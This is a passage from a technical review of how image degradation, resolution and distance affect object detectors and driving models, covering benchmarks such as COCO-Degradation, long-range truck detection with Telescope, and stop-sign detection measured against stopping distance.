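Becker and colleagues also measured how recall depends on an object's size in the network input, expressed as the square root of its box area. The small YOLOv10 model detected a quarter of objects at 5.6 pixels, half at 8.7 and three quarters at 14.3. The relation was the same whatever the input size, which supports the view that tiles and larger inputs help in the same way. The person at 50 metres measures about 7 pixels in a 640-pixel input and 22 at native resolution. If the drone results carried over to street video, the detector would miss that person more often than not in the 640-pixel input and usually detect them at native resolution.

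Size and detail do not account for all the misses. Becker and colleagues took objects that were large in the native image and removed detail by a factor of two or four. They compared these with objects that really were small, enlarged to the same size in the input. Both groups then had about the same detail and covered the same number of pixels. At an input size of 1,280 pixels and a confidence threshold of 0.25, recall was:

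| Objects | Recall |
|---|---|
| Large, with full detail | 0.825 |
| Large, detail reduced 2 times | 0.800 |
| Small, enlarged 2 times | 0.710 |
| Large, detail reduced 4 times | 0.670 |
| Small, enlarged 4 times | 0.419 |

Halving the detail lowered recall on large objects by only 0.025, but recall on small objects was another 0.090 lower. Reducing the detail by a factor of four lowered recall on large objects by 0.155, and the remaining gap was 0.251. Becker and colleagues attribute this gap to the small objects themselves, which are often half-hidden or crowded together. In these drone images, those conditions mattered more than missing pixels, and neither a sharper camera nor a larger input would close the gap completely.

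## Tests with simulated camera degradation

Most tests of degraded cameras imitate dirt, poor focus, noise and compression in software, because degrading a labelled photograph is much cheaper than filming and labelling the same scene with a faulty camera. A program applies one fault to a set of labelled photographs, at a severity usually graded from 1 to 5, and runs the detector on the results. The harm is the drop in the detector's score compared with its score on the original photographs. The original labels still apply as long as the fault doesn't move the objects in the image.

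### From ImageNet-C to COCO-Degradation

In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C, which applies fifteen kinds of corruption at five severity levels to ImageNet photographs to test classifiers. That year, Michaelis and colleagues extended the method to detectors with COCO-C, which has nineteen corruptions and applies each to every image at every level. *Benchmarking Object Detection Robustness against Real-World Corruptions* (2024) replaced these general corruptions with simulated camera faults, such as a damaged focus motor or a bad data cable.

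Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, combine several of these collections in a benchmark called COCO-Degradation. It has 19 corruptions in the style of ImageNet-C, 24 distortions from research on image quality and 16 simulated camera faults. With five levels of each and 5,000 COCO validation images, a full test covers almost 1.5 million degraded images.

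The benchmark sorts faults by how they change the picture and by where they arise, which can be the environment, the lens and sensor, the camera's image processing or the transfer of data. Defocus varies with an object's distance, motion blur depends on movement and exposure time, and smoothing from the camera's noise reduction is often uniform across the image. Sorting by appearance alone would group all three as blur. Becker and colleagues warn that a detector that tolerates artificial Gaussian blur may still fail under motion blur or real defocus. They class loss of resolution as a processing fault, which fits operations that pixelate a finished photograph without simulating a coarser sensor.

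They also measure how strong each level really is. One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255 ÷ e)

where e is the root-mean-square difference between the pixel values of the original and degraded images, on a scale from 0 to 255. A PSNR of 28 dB means a typical difference of about 10, and 20 dB a difference of about 25. Lower values mean stronger degradation, and 50 dB means no measurable change. These are some of the averages:

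| Fault | Collection | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | ImageNet-C style | 27.5 | 22.9 | 20.8 |
| Gaussian blur | image quality | 50.0 | 27.4 | 21.3 |
| Pixelation | ImageNet-C style | 27.7 | 24.5 | 23.5 |
| Pixelation | image quality | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet-C style | 28.1 | 26.7 | 24.4 |
| JPEG compression | image quality | 4.9 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
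| Brightening | ImageNet-C style | 21.7 | 12.9 | 9.4 |
| Lens obstruction | camera faults | 15.9 | 15.2 | 15.4 |

The same degradation name and level can produce very different images in different software. Gaussian blur at level 1 changes nothing in one collection but has an easily measurable effect in the other, so a claim that a detector tolerates "level 3 blur" means little without the name of the software. Lens obstruction is almost as strong at level 1 as at level 5, so a flat score across those levels is not evidence that a detector tolerates a dirtier lens. Becker and colleagues note that detectors can hold steady over all five levels and fail sharply just beyond them, so the top level may also be too mild.

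The paper acknowledges that peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) doesn't predict detection. Measured by PSNR, level 5 brightening is much worse than level 5 pixelation, although a brighter image may keep most of its edges.

Some of the values look like software errors. A PSNR of 0.5 dB for JPEG compression implies that pixel values typically change by about 240 out of 255, which would nearly turn black into white. Pixelation has the same low PSNR at every level, which is just as implausible. Five other image-quality distortions, including impulse noise, have a PSNR of 50 dB at all levels, so they apparently have no effect on the image.

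The main detection tests used the medium-sized YOLOv10 model. Becker and colleagues repeated them with the medium-sized YOLOv9 and YOLO11 models and with RT-DETR, a transformer detector, all with an input size of 640 pixels. They report that ImageNet-C corruptions generally lowered AP more than image-quality distortions at the same level, which they attribute to the two collections' different purposes. If the detection tests used the same faulty distortions, the five that do nothing would explain part of the difference. Simulated camera faults caused more abrupt failures than either collection.

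The benchmark doesn't break down detection scores by object size, so it can't show whether blur or pixelation harms detection of small objects more than large ones. It also counts boxes with a confidence as low as 0.001, so the fall in AP may understate how much detection worsens in a system with a higher confidence threshold.

### Blur and noise by object size

Ullah, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *OD-VIRAT*, do give scores by object size. They trained five detector designs on surveillance video, mostly filmed from the tops of buildings at 1,920 × 1,080 or 1,280 × 720 pixels. They then degraded the test frames with Gaussian noise, motion blur, artificial snow and elastic transform, which warps the picture, and averaged the scores over all four corruptions at five levels. These are the AP scores for one of the larger versions of each design, with the relative change in brackets:

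| Detector | Small objects | Medium objects | Large objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTMDet | 30.8 → 23.6 (−23%) | 73.7 → 58.9 (−20%) | 92.0 → 79.1 (−14%) |
| YOLOX | 36.1 → 28.9 (−20%) | 63.9 → 42.0 (−34%) | 80.0 → 57.9 (−28%) |
| RetinaNet | 59.4 → 36.5 (−39%) | 88.3 → 57.0 (−35%) | 96.7 → 71.9 (−26%) |
| DETR | 26.5 → 16.7 (−37%) | 66.0 → 44.3 (−33%) | 90.8 → 63.3 (−30%) |
| Deformable DETR | 64.9 → 30.7 (−53%) | 88.2 → 61.3 (−30%) | 97.5 → 87.0 (−11%) |

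Four of the five detectors lost the largest share of their score on small objects, while YOLOX lost the smallest share on them. Deformable DETR, the best detector on clean images, lost more than half its AP on small objects but only a ninth on large ones. A buyer who compared only scores on clean images would miss these losses.

Elastic transform may exaggerate the loss for small objects. It moves parts of the image, but in COCO-Degradation the labelled boxes stay where they were. If Ullah and colleagues also left the boxes in place, a detector that correctly finds a displaced object gets a lower IoU, especially if the object is small. The size of this effect is unclear because they average over the four corruptions. They did not test loss of resolution, and all five designs are several years old.

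Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025), in *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, used a newer family, YOLO12, on COCO. They compared blur with noise but did not break down their results by object size. Low noise had a standard deviation of 10 to 30 on the 0–255 scale, and medium noise had one of 35 to 55.

| YOLO12 model | AP, clean images | Loss, medium blur | Loss, low noise | Loss, medium noise |
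|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 40.5 | 13.1% | 24.5% | 59.3% |
| Medium | 52.3 | 12.3% | 13.3% | 31.6% |
| Extra large | 55.1 | 11.9% | 11.1% | 27.2% |

Blur lowered every model's score by about the same percentage, while noise lowered the smallest model's score by more than twice as much as the largest model's. This is probably because blur destroys fine detail that no network can recover, whereas noise leaves a pattern that a larger network can still partly detect. Mild blur and heavy JPEG compression typically lowered scores by less than 2%. That figure is an average over all object sizes, so even slightly soft focus could cause a larger loss among the smallest objects.

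### Modelling the lens and sensor

The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) can calculate how an existing image would look through a specified camera. The user sets the width of the lens opening, the focal length, the width of a sensor pixel, the exposure time, the electronic noise and the camera's vibration, along with haze and altitude. Each setting has a physical meaning, unlike a severity level such as "level 3". For example, doubling the pixel width halves the number of pixels across an object.

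NRTK's *Demonstrating Resolution and Noise Transformations* applies this to a single VisDrone image and the smallest YOLO11 model. The camera that took the image was unknown, so the demonstration estimates its properties. It assumes an altitude of 75 metres and calculates the image scale by dividing 1.7 metres, a typical person's height, by 58 pixels, the average height of the people detected. This gives 2.9 cm per pixel for the whole image, although people in the foreground cover more pixels than those further away. The code labels several other sensor settings as guesses.

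One simulation varied the pixel width in 30 steps from 20 to 200 micrometres. The detector's score generally fell as the pixels grew, but AP50 for people stayed near 0.5 through almost the whole range. This detector resizes its images to 640 pixels on the longer side, so the people probably stayed about the same size in the network input and the test mainly measured loss of detail.

The scores by area are harder to interpret. AP for small objects declined steadily, while AP for medium objects dropped quickly. NRTK suggests that the medium objects had shrunk enough to be classed as small. If no medium objects remained, the scoring software would return −1 for "no result", which the demonstration plots as zero. The medium curve could therefore reach zero even if the detector missed nothing.

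A second test reduced the bit depth, the number of bits the sensor uses for each pixel's brightness. Scores for small and medium objects followed a similar pattern, falling sharply below about 9 or 10 bits. But the source picture is a JPEG, which normally stores 8 bits per colour, and a perfect score meant matching the detector's results on that picture. The threshold therefore reflects how the simulated sensor uses its range more than how real 8-bit cameras perform.

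The scoring method also limits what the demonstration can show. It compares the detector's output on each degraded image with its output on the original, where it found 5 people, 15 cars, 2 trucks and 1 motorcycle, so the original scores 1.0 by definition. An object that the detector missed in the original never counts as missed, even if a person can see it clearly, and small objects are the most likely to be left out in this way. Because the score averages over classes, the one motorcycle also counts as much as all 15 cars together.

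Counting missed objects accurately requires human labels and an object-by-object comparison. Pham (2026), in *Task-Sensitive Geometry of Representation Transfer for Object Detection under Image Degradation*, compared two detectors trained on degraded driving images. The second was also trained to learn from a detector given the clean originals. Pham sorted the objects into those found by both detectors, only by the first, only by the second, or by neither. The second detector had higher average accuracy but missed some objects that the first found.

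A test with simulated camera degradation can sort objects by whether the detector finds them in both the clean and the degraded image, only the clean one, only the degraded one, or neither. Suppose a street scene contains 100 people, and these groups contain 60, 15, 5 and 20 of them. The detector's true recall falls from 75% on the clean image to 65% on the degraded one. Measured against its own clean output, its recall on the degraded image is 60 out of 75, or 80%, and the 5 people found only in that image count as false detections. The 20 people it missed in both images are left out of this measurement.

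### A height threshold from 2018

Shrinking test video in small steps can show where detection starts to fail. Fang, Ding and colleagues (2018) did this with footage from fixed cameras in *Robustness Analysis of Pedestrian Detectors for Surveillance*. They reduced videos of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels in eleven steps to 64 × 36, and videos of 768 × 576 pixels to 24 × 18. The average pedestrian shrank from as much as 200 pixels to about 10.

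Accuracy stayed fairly stable until the average object height fell to about 40 pixels in a campus video and about 60 in videos of a town centre and a car park, then dropped steeply. Accuracy here is one minus the average miss rate at settings that allow between 0.01 and 1 false detection per image.

The thresholds don't apply to current detectors. All seven programs used hand-designed features instead of neural networks, and each was trained to recognise pedestrians at one fixed height, between 50 and 108 pixels. The drop came near the lower end of that range, so it probably reflects the programs' training as much as the loss of detail. The performance of the program trained at 50 pixels changed least as people got smaller in the image, but it did worse than its 100-pixel counterpart on the original town-centre video, where people were about 200 pixels high.

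Fang and colleagues also show why stability on its own is a poor measure. Two of the programs ranked as very stable under noise in the town-centre video, but their accuracy was below 0.1 even on the original footage, so noise could not lower it much.

The VisDrone tiling experiments described earlier provide a newer curve. When its scale is converted to the height of an average pedestrian in the network input, the curve shows that the small YOLOv10 model found half of all objects at about 14 pixels and three quarters at about 22. Comparing this result with the 2018 one doesn't measure progress, because the images, object classes and scoring all differ. The two results show that a height limit applies only to a particular detector and kind of scene, and that the older figures are a poor basis for a camera specification today.

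### A thermal video at two resolutions

In *LTV-YOLO*, Jirjees, Ikram and colleagues (2026) present a small detector for thermal cameras, designed to find children and other pedestrians who appear small. To test its sensitivity to resolution, they ran it on one video sequence at its native 640 × 512 pixels and again with the frames shrunk to 140 × 112. They plotted its confidence and how consistently it made detections over time, and concluded that it remained robust.

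The shrunken frames have about a twenty-first as many pixels as the native frames. If the camera's 24-degree field of view is horizontal, a child 1.2 metres tall at 50 metres is about 36 pixels tall in the native frame and 8 in the shrunken one. Such a child is hard to detect, but the comparison reports neither recall nor AP, so it does not show whether the detector found children like this at either resolution.

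Confidence plots can make a worse detector look better. Suppose a detector finds a nearby adult with a confidence of 0.9 and a distant child with 0.5. If shrinking the frame makes it miss the child, the average confidence of its detections rises from 0.7 to 0.9. A single sequence also shows the same few people repeatedly, so thousands of frames may amount to only a handful of independent tests. Jirjees and colleagues include a missed distant child among their examples of failures.

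### Simulated faults and real cameras

Shrinking a sharp photograph best imitates a camera's low-resolution mode when that mode merges neighbouring sensor cells, since both methods average the light from several cells. A cheap camera with few pixels may also have a worse lens, a sensor that collects less light, and software that sharpens and compresses the image heavily. A photograph from a good camera, shrunk to the same pixel count, would then be cleaner than the cheap camera's own image, and the test would underestimate how many objects the detector misses.

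A real lens focused on nearby objects blurs distant ones more, so it can leave a car sharp and blur the pedestrian behind it. A program that simulates defocus by blurring every pixel equally can't reproduce this, and the detector's average score may look acceptable because it still finds the large, near objects. Dirt on the lens also affects the picture unevenly. A smear might hide only the corner where a pedestrian appears, so its position can matter as much as its severity.

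NRTK's approach can reproduce more of these effects if someone has measured the camera, but a simulation built on guessed settings isn't necessarily more realistic than a simple blur filter.

The direct way to check a simulated fault is to film the same scene with a good camera and a degraded one, simulate the fault on the good images, and see whether the detector misses the same objects in the real and simulated versions. None of the experiments in this section included that comparison. Pham's pairs consist of real driving images and copies degraded by software. COCO-Degradation's severity measures need a matching clean copy of each degraded image, so they can't be applied directly to pictures from a camera that was already dirty.

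Two cameras side by side see the scene from slightly different positions, so their images can be compared object by object but not pixel by pixel. The equipment is fairly ordinary. For example, the research car that Jirjees and colleagues used already carried synchronised colour and thermal cameras, one above the other.

### Combined faults and resizing filters

Most benchmarks apply one fault at a time, although a dirty camera at night may produce images that are blurred, noisy and compressed. COCO-Degradation's published tests do this to keep the effect of severity clear, but its software can apply several faults in sequence. The "mixed" test by Karimov and colleagues also applies faults singly, giving half of the images one random fault each and leaving the other half clean, which explains why the smallest YOLO12 model lost only 7.8% of its AP in that test.

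Karimov and colleagues did find that the losses from image noise and from 8-bit conversion add up. Engineers often convert a network's numbers to 8-bit integers so that it runs faster on small devices. In the smallest YOLO12 model, this conversion lowered AP on clean images from 40.5 to 33.3, and low noise lowered the converted model's score by a further 29.4%, to about 23.5. Their table lists the loss as 29.4% because they compare each model with its own clean score, but the total loss from the original model's clean score is 42%. Testing the full-precision network on noisy images would therefore overstate how well the converted network copes once installed.

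Becker and colleagues point out that the order in which faults are simulated also matters. In a real camera, the lens blurs the light before the sensor adds noise. If a program adds the noise first, the blur weakens it. For example, averaging blocks of 3 × 3 pixels cuts independent noise to a third of its strength.

The resizing step can have the same effect. If a 1,920-pixel camera image with noise of standard deviation 45 is shrunk to 640 pixels for the network, area interpolation reduces the noise to 15. Plain bilinear interpolation skips most native pixels at this ratio, so it leaves the noise near 45 and also allows aliasing. On the scale that Karimov and colleagues used, 15 is low noise and 45 is medium noise. Those levels reduced their smallest model's AP by 24.5% and 59.3%, respectively.

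These losses were measured on COCO photographs, so they are only a rough guide to a driving camera. They still show that the choice of filter could matter as much as a large change in sensor noise. Jirjees and colleagues used bilinear interpolation to shrink their thermal frames more than fourfold. A different filter might have given better or worse detections from the same video, which is another reason not to generalize their result from this processing chain to all thermal cameras of 140 × 112 pixels.

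## Evidence from driving: distance, stopping and closed-loop tests

On a road, an object usually covers few pixels because it is far away, and it covers more as the car approaches. Detecting an object too late can therefore do as much harm as missing it completely, but a detector can also miss many distant objects without affecting the drive. Driving data, unlike photographs, can help show how detection falls with distance and whether the misses change what the vehicle does.

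### Detection beyond 250 metres

Heavy trucks need to see furthest. Ewen, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *Telescope*, put the stopping distance of a fully loaded truck at highway speed at 150 to 200 metres, while many driving benchmarks look only 80 to 100 metres ahead. They trained and tested detectors on TruckDrive, a collection of highway recordings with labelled objects up to a kilometre away. All detectors had an input size of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. The scores are mAP over ten IoU thresholds, as in COCO, on a scale from 0 to 1:

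| Detector | 0–50 m | 50–150 m | 150–250 m | Beyond 250 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telescope | 0.608 | 0.507 | 0.335 | 0.326 |
| RFLA | 0.501 | 0.320 | 0.239 | 0.185 |
| RVSA | 0.502 | 0.298 | 0.233 | 0.183 |
| UniverseNet | 0.518 | 0.334 | 0.236 | 0.145 |
| YOLO11x | 0.421 | 0.218 | 0.134 | 0.117 |
| QueryDet | 0.449 | 0.286 | 0.199 | 0.094 |
| FOVEA | 0.169 | 0.086 | 0.008 | 0.005 |

Every detector tested scores much lower on distant objects. Telescope, the new method, loses almost half its score between the nearest and farthest distance bands, and RFLA, the best earlier method, loses 63%. Beyond 250 metres, Telescope's score is 76% higher than RFLA's.

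That comparison favours Telescope in some ways. Ewen and colleagues all work for Torc Robotics, a developer of self-driving trucks, and two of them helped create TruckDrive. Telescope also starts from the image encoder of SAM 3, a large model for outlining objects, whereas most rivals started from networks trained on much smaller collections such as ImageNet. The lead over RFLA therefore doesn't measure the benefit of magnifying the distant part of the road, which is Telescope's main idea.

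### How the magnification works

Telescope processes each camera image in four steps:

1. Shrink a copy of the image to 512 × 512 pixels and estimate from it the centre and radius of a region likely to contain distant objects.
2. Stretch the original image around that centre and squeeze the area further out.
3. Shrink the warped image to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels and run the detector.
4. Convert the boxes back to their positions in the original image.

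The second step moves each point towards or away from the centre. If r is a point's distance from the centre, in units of half the image's width, and R is the radius of the region, then with the settings for TruckDrive

new distance = (1 − w) × r + w × tanh(2r), where w = (1 − r ÷ R)² inside the region and 0 outside it

For R = 1, this gives:

| Distance from centre before | Distance from centre after |
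|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 |

Objects very close to the centre become almost twice as wide and high. Between 0.3 and 0.5, the image shrinks to about three quarters of its original length in the direction of the centre, which makes room for the enlarged part. The magnification never exceeds a factor of two, so a vehicle at 500 metres looks at most as large as one at 250 metres.

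Telescope stretches the image before shrinking it for the network, so objects in the magnified region are larger and keep more of the camera's detail. Either change could improve detection, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Magnification doesn't guarantee an improvement, since FOVEA also enlarges distant regions and was the weakest detector in the comparison.

### Most of the gain came from training

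Ewen and colleagues also tested Telescope's parts separately:

| Version | 0–50 m | 50–150 m | 150–250 m | Beyond 250 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 encoder | 0.467 | 0.250 | 0.137 | 0.059 |
| SAM 3 encoder | 0.523 | 0.344 | 0.244 | 0.171 |
| SAM 3 encoder, denoising | 0.692 | 0.483 | 0.321 | 0.292 |
| SAM 3 encoder, denoising, magnification | 0.608 | 0.507 | 0.335 | 0.326 |

Denoising is a training technique in which the detector learns to restore distorted copies of the correct boxes, which gives it an early, steady signal about where boxes belong. Beyond 250 metres, replacing the DINOv3 encoder with that of SAM 3 raised the score by 0.11, denoising added another 0.12, and magnification added a further 0.03. The first three versions received the same images at the same input size, so the pixels of distant vehicles held far more usable information than the weaker versions extracted.

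Magnification also lowered the score by 0.08 within 50 metres, where a driving system has the least time to correct a mistake, and left the overall score at 0.50. Squeezing the outer part of the image presumably makes nearby objects there harder to detect. The tiling experiments suggest that running the detector on the unwarped image as well and merging the results could help. Telescope already processes a small unwarped copy, but only to choose which region to magnify.

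With magnification, mAP rose from 0.758 to 0.801 at an IoU threshold of 0.5 but fell from 0.545 to 0.494 at 0.75. This suggests that the detector found more objects but placed their boxes less exactly. That could be a good trade-off for a truck that has to slow down for an obstacle 300 metres ahead, and the score averaged across IoU thresholds understates the benefit.

The effect also seems to differ by object type. With magnification, AP rose from 0.330 to 0.454 for people but fell from 0.451 to 0.397 for debris. These figures need caution because the mean over the six classes rises from 0.51 to 0.55, while the overall mAP doesn't rise. The scores also have no margins of error, and a difference of 0.03 from a single training run could be partly due to chance.

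### Distance bands that are partly size bands

Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and radar return too little signal from objects several hundred metres away. Ewen and colleagues therefore calculated distance from the image, using the pinhole formula in reverse:

distance = focal length in pixels × average height of the class ÷ height of the box in pixels

TruckDrive's focal length is 3,304 pixels. Every object of a class gets the same assumed height, so the 250-metre boundary is really a fixed box height for each class:

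| Class | Assumed height | Box height at the 250 m boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | 2.90 m | 38 pixels |
| Car | 1.89 m | 25 pixels |
| Sign | 1.26 m | 17 pixels |
| Bike | 0.71 m | 9 pixels |
| Person | 0.70 m | 9 pixels |
| Debris | 0.41 m | 5 pixels |

These heights apply to the native image. "Beyond 250 metres" means a car less than 25 pixels high, wherever that car really was.

The formula greatly underestimates the distance to people because it assumes a height of 0.70 metres. An adult 1.7 metres tall standing 250 metres away is about 22 pixels high, which the formula converts to 103 metres. That adult would have to stand more than 600 metres from the camera to count as more than 250 metres away. The assumed height may be so low because many boxes cover only the visible part of a person.

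Partly hidden objects cause a related problem. If a barrier hides the lower half of a car and the box covers only the visible half, the formula gives twice the car's true distance. The far bands therefore include partly hidden objects as well as distant ones, and both contribute to the decline in scores. Becker and colleagues likewise attributed many of the missed small objects in their drone images to occlusion and crowding.

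A second dataset shows that box height doesn't predict the score either. Argoverse 2 contains recordings from self-driving test cars. Its cameras have a focal length of 1,682 pixels, so a car at a given distance is about half as high in the image as in TruckDrive. In the band from 150 to 250 metres, where cars are 13 to 21 pixels high, Telescope scored 0.036. It scored about nine times as high, 0.326, in TruckDrive's farthest band, where cars are also less than 25 pixels high. Telescope trained for only 5 passes through Argoverse 2, against 12 for TruckDrive, and many of the Argoverse labels mark hidden objects.

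### Seeing a stop sign in time to brake

An AP score counts a miss at 300 metres the same as one at 30. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, asked instead whether detectors recognised a stop sign while the car could still stop. They work or worked at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Their stopping distance, in metres, is

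stopping distance = speed × reaction time ÷ 3.6 + speed² ÷ (250 × friction)

with speed in kilometres per hour and reaction time in seconds. At 30 miles per hour, or 48.3 km/h, with a reaction time of one second, the car travels 13.4 metres before it brakes. On dry asphalt with a friction of 0.75 it needs another 12.4 metres, 25.8 in all. On wet asphalt with a friction of 0.25, braking takes 37.3 metres and the total is 50.7. The person at 50 metres in this report's earlier examples stands almost exactly at that wet-road limit.

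Vassilev and colleagues drove a simulated car towards a stop sign at 30 miles per hour in CARLA, an open driving simulator. They tested 972 combinations of weather, sunlight and hidden or visible signs, then 1,056 more with harsher conditions. Five detectors trained on COCO processed the images: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR. Any confidence below 0.20 was set to zero, and the five detectors' confidences were then averaged. A test passed if the average reached 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign and did not fall below 0.75 afterwards.

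The detectors passed comfortably in clear weather when the sign was fully visible. Fog and a low sun were the most harmful weather and lighting conditions, and they did more harm when part of the sign was hidden. When a parked ambulance partly covered the sign in clear weather, the average confidence was still zero at the stopping distance. It rose above 0.75 only when the car was less than 13.55 metres away. Braking alone takes 12.4 metres on dry asphalt, so the car would have had less than a tenth of a second to react.

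In some runs the confidence rose and then fell. At night in heavy rain, with the ambulance in place, it reached about 0.68 at 16.55 metres, dropped to 0.55 at 13.55 metres and recovered a metre later. A planner that reacts to each frame separately might start to brake and then stop braking.

The pass mark is an average confidence of 0.75 across the five detectors, which is strict because if one misses the sign and scores zero, the other four must average 0.94. A car that used only the best detector might pass where the group fails. But the test is lenient in heavy rain, because the study used the dry-road distance of 25.55 metres for every run. On a wet road, the car would have to detect the sign from about twice as far away, where it appears half as tall in the image.

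### Two drives with a real car

Vassilev and colleagues also drove a real car towards a stop sign with a person standing partly in front of it. A human controlled the car in both drives, so the detections had no effect on its movement.

| | 10 miles per hour | 25 miles per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance | about 6 m | about 19 m |
| Average confidence first reaches 0.75 | at about 28 m | at about 13 m |
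| What happened in between | fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 m, recovered at about 7 m | stayed near zero from 39 m to 19 m |

At 25 miles per hour, all five detectors missed the sign until it was too late for a comfortable stop, so their agreement that there was no sign did not make that result reliable.

Object size alone does not explain either failure. If the camera's settings were the same in both drives, the sign covered the same number of pixels at 28 metres in both, yet the detectors found it with high confidence in one drive and detected nothing in the other. In the slower drive, their confidence fell sharply at 10 metres, when the sign was nearly three times as tall in the image as at 28 metres. The person in front of the sign is a more likely cause, and motion blur may have contributed at the higher speed. The experiment had only one drive at each speed, so it can't separate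 these causes or show how often such failures happen.

The study covers only stop signs and never varied the camera's resolution. Its authors acknowledge that CARLA's images are not photorealistic and lack the motion blur of a real camera. The study's useful contribution on small objects is its method, which turns a detector's output into a distance at which a decision is still possible.

The two real drives also call for different remedies. A tracker, which predicts where a known object will be in the next frame, could fill the short gap in detections in the slower drive, but it could not help in the faster one, where there was no earlier detection to continue. Radecki, Campbell and Matzen (2016), in *All Weather Perception*, built a tracker for a self-driving Chevrolet Tahoe at Cornell University and tested it in snow, rain, fog and darkness. It estimates which measurement belongs to which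 object, how each object moves and what it is. Because it combines a camera with lidar and radar, another sensor can supply the first detection when the camera fails, at least for objects within that sensor's range.

### Driving plans that change little at lower resolution

The strongest evidence that resolution matters little for driving comes from Huang and colleagues, whose proof about degraded sensors appeared earlier. They tested models that turn camera images directly into a driving plan, without necessarily producing a list of detected objects. A plan specifies where the car should be every half second for the next four seconds.

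The researchers made two kinds of degraded copy of each recorded street image. For the first, they removed the outer part of the image and enlarged the rest to the original dimensions. For the second, they shrank the whole image and enlarged it again. They then measured the average distance between corresponding points in the plan for each copy and the plan for the original. The images came from Singapore, Boston, Las Vegas and Pittsburgh, about 120 from each.

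Across all seven models with cameras, cropping images to 56% of their pixels moved the driving plans 2.2 to 5.7 times as far as lowering the resolution to the same pixel count. The smallest ratio in any single city was 1.9. For six of the seven models, the plans moved less when the resolution was lowered to a ninth of the pixels than when the outer 19% of the image was cropped. Huang and colleagues therefore advise developers to reduce resolution before field of view if they must sacrifice one.

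The result makes sense for ordinary driving because a lane, a junction and the car in front all cover many pixels and remain visible in a blurred image. But a narrow view can cut out the road the car is about to enter. In turns, the position the car would reach two seconds later fell outside a moderately cropped image 79.7% of the time.

Part of the difference comes from the way the test works. Cropping an image to the middle 75% of its width and height and enlarging the result makes every object 1.33 times as large, so a car 20 metres away appears to be 15 metres away. The plan may therefore change because distances look wrong as well as because part of the scene is missing. The lower-resolution copy keeps every object at its original size, so it tests only the loss of detail. If a model shrinks its images anyway, that copy may have lost little detail that the model would have used.

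The effect of lower resolution was also not always small. Cropping moved the plans of DriveVLA-W0, one of the most sensitive models, by 1.19 metres on average. This was 2.2 times the effect of lower resolution, which must therefore have moved the plans by about half a metre.

### What an average change in plans can hide

Missed pedestrians are rare, so they barely affect an average over ordinary street scenes. If one of the 480 images shows a distant person about to cross, and missing that person shifts the planned path by 5 metres, the average rises by only about 0.01 metres. The average change could therefore be negligible even if the lower resolution made the model miss every such person.

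The measure also compares each plan only with the same model's plan for the original image, so it shows no change if the model missed a person in both images. The NRTK demonstration had the same weakness.

Results on NAVSIM, the related driving benchmark, suggest that few situations depend on seeing small objects. NAVSIM scores plans from 0 to 100 for safety, progress and comfort, using recordings from the same four cities. A model that received only the state of its own vehicle, with no images and so no way to see pedestrians, scored 65.5 overall and 78.9 in Las Vegas. The models with cameras scored between 83.4 and 91.2 overall.

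The comparison of cropping and resolution uses changes in plans instead of benchmark scores, so the image-free score doesn't invalidate it. But both kinds of test consist mostly of routine traffic. They can show that lower resolution doesn't impair routine driving, but they would need many more scenes with small, dangerous objects to show that lower resolution is safe.

### Degraded images in closed-loop tests

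In a closed-loop test, the model's plan steers the car and affects what the car meets next, so errors can build up to a collision. Huang and colleagues ran four models through five simulated routes in CARLA, each with three traffic patterns. The table shows the results for images reduced to 60% of their width and height, which leaves 36% of the pixels. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other violations.

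| Model | Score: original | Score: lower resolution | Score: cropped | Runs with a collision: original | Lower resolution | Cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 85.7 | 82.7 | 64.0 | 1 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| SimLingo | 94.0 | 94.0 | 71.4 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| UniAD | 66.5 | 67.8 | 65.8 | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| VAD | 65.6 | 70.3 | 52.8 | 4 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 7 of 15 |

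With the original images, 12 of 60 runs across all four models included a collision, compared with 12 at lower resolution and 27 with cropped images. These counts are better evidence than the changes in plans because they measure collisions directly. They rule out the idea that a moderate loss of detail generally makes these models crash.

SimLingo had no collisions in 15 runs at lower resolution, but this result can't rule out a small added risk. A model that collides in 18% of runs would still have a 5% chance of completing 15 runs without a collision. The runs also cover only five routes, so they are less informative than 15 runs on separate routes. And the reduction in resolution was mild compared with the effect of a faulty camera. A person 34 pixels high would keep as much detail as one about 20 pixels high, a size that the drone detector in the tiling experiments usually found.

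Another simulated test suggests that the routes seldom require a quick reaction to something new. Huang and colleagues froze each camera's image at random for up to three seconds at a time, while the model still received the car's current speed and position. Each camera was frozen for roughly a quarter of the drive. SimLingo still had no collisions, UniAD's collision rate stayed at 0.40, and VAD's rose only from 0.27 to 0.30, though TCP's rose from 0.07 to 0.20. Since images up to three seconds old made little difference to most of the models, the same drives are unlikely to reveal the harm from noticing a distant pedestrian one second late.

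Blacking out part of the image did more damage. When a black rectangle covered a quarter of every camera image, in a new place in each frame, SimLingo's collision rate rose from 0 to 0.30 and TCP's rose from 0.07 to 0.40. The two models with six cameras had no more collisions than before. SimLingo still completed every route, so its completion rate alone would not have shown the danger. The rectangle only roughly simulates dirt, which stays in one place and can hide the same part of the road for a whole journey.

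### When a larger input arrives too late

Larger inputs and extra tiles add processing time, and Huang and colleagues measured how much a delay can increase collisions. Without a time limit, the driving model SimLingo completed every route in one simulated town with no collisions. When they required a new plan within 500 milliseconds and repeated the last steering and speed command whenever the plan was late, SimLingo collided on 80% of the routes in that town and on 80 to 90% in all three towns they tested.

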